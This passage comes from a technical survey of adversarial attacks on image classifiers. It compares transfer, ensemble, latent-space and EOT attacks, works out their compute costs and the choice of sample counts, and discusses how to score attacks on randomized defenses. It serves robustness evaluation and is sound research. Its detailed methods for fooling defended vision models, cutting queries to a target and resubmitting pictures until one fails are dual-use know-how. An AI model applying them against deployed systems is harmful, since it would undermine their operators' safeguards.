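| With random resizing | 53.3% | 55.9% | 60.7% |

Success more than tripled with no extra gradients. Plain PGD on an ensemble of three surrogates needed three gradients per step and reached only 34.6%, so smoothing one surrogate's gradient helped more here than adding two surrogates.

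### Is convolution better than sampling?

Xiang and colleagues also compared their attack with EOT-50 over 50 steps, which used 2,500 gradients and took 56.6 seconds per picture. AI-DIM, which combines affine smoothing with random resizing, used 10 gradients and took 0.57 seconds. Averaged over a range of rotations, scalings and shifts, AI-DIM's success rate on Inception-v3, the surrogate, was 94.0%, compared with 77.9% for EOT. The gap was wider on Inception-v4 (87.1% compared with 51.4%) and on an adversarially trained network (69.5% compared with 14.8%).

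The EOT attack seems to have been badly tuned. It fooled the surrogate on only 82.3% of unrotated pictures, while PGD fooled it on 100% with 10 gradients. EOT's success rate stayed between 82.1% and 82.5% at every rotation from −30 to 30 degrees, so rotation barely affected it, but it failed on almost a fifth of the pictures each time. More draws per step are unlikely to fix these failures.

Random resizing also accounts for much of AI-DIM's lead, since DIM without smoothing already reached 94.9% on the surrogate at −30 degrees. Comparing AI-PGD with ordinary PGD isolates the effect of smoothing. The table gives success rates on the surrogate in percent, and its last two rows combine a rotation of 30 degrees with a shift of 20 pixels in each direction.

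| Transformation of the finished picture | PGD, 10 gradients | AI-PGD, 10 gradients | EOT, 2,500 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 82.3 |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 56.8 | 84.6 | 82.4 |
| Rotation, shift, scale 0.5 | 38.7 | 82.0 | 52.6 |
| Rotation, shift, scale 1.5 | 41.7 | 61.5 | 81.9 |

Smoothing made PGD far more robust to all three transformations, but at a scale of 1.5 even this weak version of EOT did 20 points better than smoothed PGD. An attacker who has access to the model and knows which transformations the image will undergo therefore still has a reason to sample them. That reason is weaker in a transfer attack, because no sampled transformation reproduces the target model.

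Kernel size acts like the range of transformations in EOT. Success rose with kernel size up to about 15 by 15 and then mostly leveled off or fell, except on the adversarially trained network, where it kept rising. On untransformed pictures, a uniform kernel, which smooths more than the usual bell-shaped one, lowered success on Inception-v4 from 69.3% to 48.5% but raised it on the adversarially trained network from 39.2% to 52.3%. Since a larger kernel needs no extra gradients, these results show that averaging over more transformations can weaken an attack even when it adds almost no computation.

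Transfer can also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Xiang and colleagues used transferred pictures as starting points for NES, the query attack that estimates gradients from the target's scores. Against the adversarially trained network, NES needed an average of 1,827 queries when it started from the original picture, 1,045 from a PGD picture and 183 from an AI-DIM picture. Making the AI-DIM picture took ten steps on three surrogates, or 30 gradients, which the target's owner could not observe.

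### Averaging over surrogates

Changing the picture does not remove b, so some attackers also average over models. In an ensemble attack, each step averages the outputs or losses of several surrogates. The benchmark tested this with ResNet-50 and three other convolutional networks as surrogates and the four transformers as unseen targets. A plain ensemble attack succeeded against the transformers on 54.4% of pictures, compared with 22.8% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone.

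Sampling a surrogate's weights provides more models without training each from scratch. More Bayesian Attack (MBA) fine-tunes a network once to estimate a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible different weights are given the training data. It then draws several sets of weights from this distribution and attacks their average loss. This is EOT with random weights in place of random transformations, and each set of weights requires computing another gradient.

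MBA succeeded on 71.0% of pictures against the four transformers, 16.6 points more than the plain ensemble. Its lead was larger in targeted attacks, which ran for 300 steps. MBA reached the chosen class on 40.7% of pictures and the plain ensemble on 0.6%, although both usually succeeded on ResNet-50 itself.

The two attacks may not have started from the same networks. According to the benchmark, all its ensemble attacks used the four convolutional networks. But Ghost Networks, which makes variants of a surrogate by randomly switching off parts of it and altering its skip connections, fooled Inception-v3 on only 51.6% of pictures. An attack using Inception-v3's gradients should have done much better, so Ghost Networks probably used ResNet-50 alone. If MBA did too, varying one network's weights helped more than using four different architectures.

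More complex ways of combining the surrogates helped much less. In Wang and colleagues' results, averaged over all thirteen models, the plain ensemble scored 66.8%, while four attacks that adapt the weights or adjust the gradients scored 66.2%, 67.1%, 59.7% and 65.3%. The paper nevertheless concludes that such methods outperform plain averaging, citing these four. The first, the variance-reduced ensemble attack, had earlier outperformed ordinary ensembles when combined with another transfer method. On its own, it didn't improve transfer here, probably because four surrogates leave little sampling variance to remove.

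### EOT in a generative model's latent space

*Latent Transfer Attack* (LTA) converts the picture to a compact code with the encoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then adjusts the code so that the decoded picture fools the surrogate. The decoder tends to turn small changes in the code into smooth, coherent changes in the picture. Because the decoder produces pictures of 256 by 256 pixels and most classifiers take 224 by 224, each step averages the loss over four random resizes and crops. An attack of 150 steps therefore uses 600 gradients per picture.

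The paper tests the attack with and without these random changes, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Success rates are averages over nine networks, including the surrogate.

| Version of the attack | Without EOT | With EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Latent code only | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| With a penalty for exceeding ε | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| With smoothing of the latent code | 82.0% | 90.3% |
| With both (the default) | 81.9% | 89.9% |

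The paper calls EOT the main driver of transfer, but optimizing the latent code already reached 96.8% without it. EOT's effect is clearer in the failures, which it reduced by 41% in the basic version and 44% in the default one. The versions without EOT presumably used a single fixed resize, so the table doesn't separate the effect of random resizing from that of computing four times as many gradients. A run with one random resize per step would show whether the averaging or the variety mattered, since it would still sample 150 different resizes over 150 steps.

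LTA's high success rates aren't comparable with those of attacks with a strict budget. LTA penalizes changes larger than ε but doesn't forbid them, and raising ε from 4/255 to 32/255 barely affected its success. The reported pixel error also implies that many pictures exceeded the limit. If no pixel value changes by more than 16 brightness levels, the typical change can't exceed 16. LTA's typical change was about 20 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and about 29 with VGG-16, which gave its best results.

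The next table shows each attack's success on eight unseen networks and its running time per image, measured on the same hardware. BFA and P2FA attack the surrogate's internal features instead of only its final scores.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Seconds per picture | Typical change, in brightness levels | Success on unseen networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 0.5 | 13 | 46.2% |
| ANDA | 1.6 | 11 | 70.9% |
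| BFA | 2.2 | 12 | 82.2% |
| P2FA | 22.7 | 12 | 81.3% |
| LTA | 38.1 | 20 | 88.7% |

BFA takes four times as long as GI-FGSM and adds 36 points. LTA takes 18 times as long as BFA and adds another 6.5 points, but makes much larger changes. P2FA takes ten times as long as BFA and does no better. Running time is not the same as a count of gradients, but in this comparison an attacker with fixed computing time would gain more from a better objective than from LTA's 600 gradients.

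### Targeted transfer

Targeted attacks transfer far less often than untargeted ones. In the benchmark, untargeted BSR fooled the seven undefended networks on 84.5% of pictures in ten steps. Targeted BSR succeeded on 27.0%, even with 300 steps and a 100% success rate on the surrogate.

The simpler Logit attack raises the target class's score directly over 300 steps. It averaged 14.6% on the same networks, but it reached only 57.2% on ResNet-50 itself, so in this test it failed on many pictures even without transfer. Attacks that used more varied copies did much better. Everywhere Attack, which attacks many regions of the picture, reached 54.0%. Learning to Transform (L2T), which searches for the best combination of transformations at each step, reached 77.6%.

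L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, and Wang and colleagues included it only for reference. Its result goes against their conclusion that transformations built for targeted attacks generally work better. Its search may also take considerable extra computation, which the table of success rates doesn't show. Against the adversarially trained network and randomized smoothing, even L2T produced the chosen class only 0.2% and 0% of the time, respectively.

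## Counting the cost and choosing the number of samples

Most of the comparisons so far have counted only gradients. The full cost of testing a defense on one picture also includes the random transformations and the predictions that show whether the attack worked:

$$\text{cost} = k\,m\,(c_f + c_b + t_f + t_b) \;+\; R\,v\,(c_f + t_f)$$

Here c_f and c_b are the times for a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, and t_f and t_b are the times for the same passes through the transformation. The evaluator repeats the final prediction R times, and each prediction is a vote over v passes. Random restarts multiply the first term by the number of starts.

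An attacker needs the gradient for the image but not for the network's weights, so a backward pass can take about as long as a forward pass. If the transformations take little compute, PGD-100 with EOT-20 then takes about as long as 4,000 forward passes. Scoring the result with 20 predictions, each a vote over 100 forward passes, adds 2,000. If the defense votes over 500 passes, scoring takes 10,000, more than twice as long as the attack. But the outcome of a vote that large seldom changes from one prediction to the next, so the evaluator can usually make fewer predictions.

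### When batching saves time

Computing all m gradients of a step in one batch saves time only if part of the hardware would otherwise be idle. Suppose a graphics processor can handle up to 500 pictures per round, counting copies. Attacking a single picture takes 1,000 rounds with PGD-1,000 but only 100 with PGD-100 and EOT-10, although both use 1,000 gradients. In a benchmark of 1,000 pictures, both attacks can fill every batch, so each takes 2,000 rounds.

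Memory use grows with batch size because the backward pass needs the intermediate results for every copy. If m copies don't fit in memory, the attacker can compute their gradients one at a time and add them up, as the attack library Torchattacks does in its version of PGD with EOT. This needs memory for only one copy per picture, but each step takes m times as long as with one copy. With diffusion purifiers, even one copy may not fit without checkpointing or a shortened chain.

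Batching also fails to reduce gradient noise if the defense makes one random choice for the whole batch, because all m copies share that choice and their average is as noisy as a single gradient. An evaluator can check for this by sending several identical copies in one batch and seeing whether the outputs differ.

### What AutoAttack's random mode costs

AutoAttack's mode for randomized models runs Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size, once with each of two loss functions. Each run averages 20 gradients per step and takes the 100 steps set by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The total is 2 × 100 × 20 = 4,000 gradients per image, compared with 200 at one gradient per step. If the first run succeeds on an image, AutoAttack skips the second, and the total for that image is about 2,000.

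Melis and colleagues report a run time of 74 seconds for about 98 gradients on each of 1,000 pictures, using one adversarially trained network. At that speed, 4,000 gradients per picture would take about 50 minutes for all 1,000 pictures, and 200 would take about two and a half minutes.

Croce and Hein's own evaluation of randomized defenses took even more computation. They added a version of the Square attack that kept a change only if it improved the loss on average over 20 forward passes. With 1,000 trial changes, the attack used 20,000 forward passes per picture. For one slow defense, they cut the test set to 1,000 pictures. In all nine tests, accuracy was lower than the defense's designers had reported.

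Six of those nine results did not depend on averaging. They concern JEM, a classifier that adds noise to a picture and then adjusts the picture to look more realistic. Croce and Hein judged that the randomness had little influence in one version, JEM-0, so they attacked it with one gradient per step and five restarts, or 500 gradients per attack instead of 2,000. They then tested the pictures this attack produced on the other versions. At ε = 8/255, JEM-10's accuracy was 9.9%, compared with the 47.6% its designers had reported.

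Noise could also make Auto-PGD shorten its steps too early, which may be one reason AutoAttack did badly on random transformations. At certain checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss. Croce and Hein describe averaging for the step direction, but not for these loss comparisons. If noise dominates the comparisons, the loss appears to rise only about half the time, so the attack halves its step size at every checkpoint. In a run of 100 steps, the step size would then fall from 2ε to ε/8 by step 70, even if the attack was making progress.

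### Sample counts in attacks and tools

Users of attack software often get their sample count from the default settings. Torchattacks uses two draws per step for PGD with EOT and one for its version of Auto-PGD, with 10 steps each. SecML-Torch, another attack library, uses 10 draws. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has no default, so the user has to choose a number.

A few researchers tested several numbers of samples before choosing one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this when they evaluated hierarchical random switching in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*. This defense divides a network into blocks, keeps several separately trained versions of each block, and picks one version of each at random for every prediction.

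| Attack or tool | Draws per step | Steps | Gradients per picture | Basis for the number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torchattacks, Auto-PGD | 1 | 10 | 10 | Default |
| Torchattacks, PGD with EOT | 2 | 10 | 20 | Default |
| SecML-Torch | 10 | – | none, forward passes only | Default |
| Hierarchical random switching | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No significant gain above 10 in a pilot test |
| Semantic segmentation | 10 | – | – | Set for that study |
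| *Stochastic Security* | 15 | 50 | up to 750 | Saves computing time |
| AutoAttack, random mode | 20 | 2 × 100 | up to 4,000 | Same for all models |
| Random cropping, random resizing | 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | Set for these defenses |
| Statistical detection | 40 | 100 | 4,000 | Set for this defense |

The two Torchattacks defaults are useful for checking that the code runs but far too small for an evaluation. An attack with 20 gradients uses half a percent of AutoAttack's budget.

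SecML-Torch's 10 samples can't be compared with the other sample counts because each is a loss evaluation rather than a gradient. The library separately adds each of five random noise patterns to the original picture and subtracts each from it, then estimates the gradient from the differences in the loss. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 pixel values, the estimate's cosine similarity to the true gradient is only about √(5/3,072), or 0.04, even if the model is deterministic and its loss is linear. One backward pass through such a model would give the exact gradient, so it is the better choice for an attacker who can run one.

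The pilot test on hierarchical random switching is better evidence, but it may be weak evidence about attacks with smaller steps. Wang and colleagues report a step size of 0.1. If this is on the same scale as the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, it is larger than the whole allowed range at ε = 8/255, which is about 0.063 wide. Every sign step would then push each pixel value to one of its two limits, so the attack could not average over steps and its final picture would depend only on the signs of the last average gradient. PGD succeeded on 51.1% of pictures at this ε, and a smaller step size might have raised that figure with or without more draws.

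### The gradient noise scale

People who train neural networks must similarly choose how many training examples to average at each step. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, relate this choice to the gradient noise scale, written here as B. In its simplest form, B is V/‖g‖², the same ratio as r.

Suppose the loss curves downward equally in every direction, with curvature c. A step of size η along the average of m gradients then raises the loss by an expected

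$$\eta\lVert g\rVert^2 - \frac{c\,\eta^2}{2}\lVert g\rVert^2\left(1+\frac{B}{m}\right)$$

The best step size is 1/(c(1 + B/m)), and it achieves a fraction 1/(1 + B/m) of the gain from an exact gradient. The attack therefore needs more steps by the inverse of that fraction. If k_min is the number of steps with exact gradients, the number of steps and the total number of gradients C are

$$k = k_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B}{m}\right), \qquad C = k\,m = C_{\min}\left(1+\frac{m}{B}\right)$$

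with C_min = B × k_min. The table shows what this means for different values of m.

| Draws per step, m | Steps, relative to the minimum | Gradients, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| B/10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| B/2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| 2B | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10B | 1.1 | 11 |

An attacker who cares only about the total number of gradients should keep m well below B. An attacker with idle hardware can raise m to about B, where the number of steps and the total number of gradients are each twice their minimum. Beyond that, extra draws save few steps and require many more gradients.

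Däubener and Fischer's measurements put r at roughly 28 for the infinite mixture and roughly 1 for the networks with input noise. Going from one draw to 20 would therefore use about 1.7 times as many gradients to reach the same loss on the infinite mixture, but over ten times as many on the networks with input noise, so no single default number of draws suits both.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on tasks from digit recognition to the video game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within about a factor of 10, across tasks where that size ranged from 20 examples to over 10 million. They also tried Adam, which largely removes the gradient's length from the step, much as taking the sign does. Adam's best step size initially grew as a power of the batch size, with an exponent between 0.5 and 1. The √m rule for sign steps has an exponent of 0.5, at the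 lower end of that range.

Still, the formulas were derived for training and assume plain gradient steps of the ideal size, with no limit ε. A sign step depends on the noise in each entry of the gradient separately, and McCandlish and colleagues warn that these entries can have very different noise scales. Skewed noise is a more serious problem because it can violate the assumption that extra steps always make up for fewer draws.

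The noise scale also grows during a run. In training, the largest useful batch typically grew tenfold or more. This growth is a reason to raise m late in an attack, as in the schedule for k-winners-take-all.

Wang and colleagues measured something close to the noise scale on attacked models, the standard deviation of the input gradient. It rose from 0.03 for stochastic activation pruning to 0.80 for the largest version of their own defense, and defenses with a higher standard deviation tended to resist PGD better. But they don't give the length of the mean gradient, so B can't be calculated from their figures. Resistance also didn't rise evenly with the standard deviation. The smallest version of their defense had a standard deviation only 15% higher than that of a network with normally distributed noise in its layers, yet it stopped 61% of attacks, compared with 40% for that network.

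The shape of the noise may explain part of that difference. Wang and colleagues drew 200 gradients for one pixel value and found a single peak for every defense except their own, where the pattern was less clear. Choosing among separately trained blocks could well produce clusters of gradients, in which case neither the standard deviation nor B would be enough to choose m. Däubener and Fischer's figures allow a rough estimate of B, but they don't show whether B predicts the best m for an attack either.

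### Tuning an attack within a budget

Even a rough value of B tells an evaluator where to start. To estimate it, one can draw perhaps 100 gradients at the same picture and average the cosine over all pairs. If the gradients have similar lengths, then

$$B \approx \frac{1}{\text{average cosine between pairs}} - 1$$

so an average cosine of 0.1 means that B is about 9. It is tempting to divide the measured variance by the squared length of the average gradient instead, but noise makes that average too long. With 10 draws and a true B of 28, this method would give about 7. Since B changes during a run, it is worth measuring on several pictures, both at the start and partway through an attack.

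The same draws can reveal skewed noise. The evaluator averages half of them and checks how often single gradients from the other half have the same sign as that average. If they agree less than 50% of the time for pixel values whose average gradient is large, a single-gradient sign attack is likely to move those values in the wrong direction.

The next step is to compare different ways of dividing the same number of gradients between steps and draws. With 1,000 gradients per picture, an evaluator could try 1,000 steps with one draw each, 250 with 4, 100 with 10 and 25 with 40. Each version needs its own search over step sizes, starting from sizes that grow roughly as √m, where m is the number of draws per step. If the best result is at the smallest or largest size tried, the range was too narrow. Adding momentum to each version requires no extra gradients.

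Testing four divisions with four step sizes each on 200 pictures takes 3.2 million gradients, fewer than AutoAttack's random mode may use on 1,000 pictures. A success rate near 50% on 200 pictures has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the best of the 16 results will probably look better than it is. Running the two or three best attacks again on new pictures gives a fairer comparison.

After that, the evaluator can double the budget and tune again. A single long run is a poor guide to the results for smaller budgets, because the best step size depends on the budget. In Croce and Hein's tests on deterministic models, Auto-PGD raised the loss more slowly when it was given more steps, but it reached a higher final loss. PGD with momentum and a fixed step size tended to level off too early at every step size they tried. A flat curve at one step size is therefore weak evidence that an attack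 has converged. If success changes by no more than sampling error over two doublings, with k, m and the step size retuned each time, more compute is unlikely to help that attack.

A biased gradient can still produce a plateau, so a check that uses no gradients is useful. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) suggest fixing the defense's random seed and searching a grid of points around the picture in one to six dimensions. They tested the grid on k-winners-take-all, which is already deterministic. Of the pictures that at least one of their search methods could break, the grid broke 95% and PGD with a single start broke 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. With nine points along each of six dimensions, the grid needs up to 531,441 forward passes per picture, so it is practical for only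 a few pictures.

Lucas and colleagues also tested DiffPure with fixed noise. Under AutoAttack's version of PGD, accuracy was 88% with fresh noise for every prediction and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Accuracy rose to 83% when the defense alternated between two patterns and to 88% with three. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, since most of it remains without randomness.

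An attacker who knows all three patterns can compute the exact average gradient from three gradients per step, which should make the defense much easier to attack than one with unlimited patterns. Accuracy was the same in both cases, which suggests that the attack didn't do this. The gap between 67% and 88% may therefore be mostly due to the attack handling changing noise badly.

### Scoring attacks on random models

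Repeated tries against a randomized model can produce an error by chance, as happens with AutoAttack's stopping rule. If the model classifies a picture correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. At p = 0.99, an attacker who submits the same picture 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one error. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

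The success rate therefore depends on what counts as success. For example, one attack might make the model misclassify every picture 30% of the time, while another might make it misclassify 30% of the pictures every time and never affect the rest.

| Measure of success | Every picture wrong 30% of the time | 30% of pictures always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average over single predictions | 30% | 30% |
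| At least one error in 10 tries | 97% | 30% |
| Wrong in most predictions | 0% | 30% |

The average error rate over fresh predictions is the natural measure for an attacker who gets one try. If the attacker can retry freely, the chance of at least one error matters more. If the defense votes over many predictions, an attack succeeds only on pictures that the model misclassifies most of the time. An evaluator who records the error rate for each picture can report all three measures.

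A few repetitions are enough to estimate the average over many pictures, because the errors for different pictures largely cancel. Croce and Hein scored every attack five times, and AutoAttack's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.85 points or less. Showing that one picture reliably fools the model takes many more predictions. To be 95% confident that the model gets a picture wrong at least 95% of the time, an evaluator needs 59 predictions, all of them wrong.

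Repetition also matters during the attack, when the attacker chooses which version of the picture to keep. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAttackFix*, changed AutoAttack to score each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. They report that this raised success against diffusion purifiers by up to 10 percentage points. The chosen candidate may have scored well partly by luck, so its final score should come from new predictions.

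Lucas and colleagues use the formula p^N to argue that randomness weakens a defense. They compared randomized smoothing with a version that used the same noise for every prediction. An attacker who kept resubmitting the same picture succeeded more often against the random version, even when each prediction was a vote over 100 noisy copies. Resubmitting doesn't help against the fixed version because it always gives the same answer for the same picture.

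That comparison assumes that the attacker never alters the picture between tries. Small alterations could also change the fixed version's answers and reduce its advantage. The formula also applies to unaltered pictures. If the model gets one right 99% of the time, 100 tries give the same 63% chance of at least one error. An evaluator who allows the attacker N tries should therefore also report the error rate over N tries on unaltered pictures.
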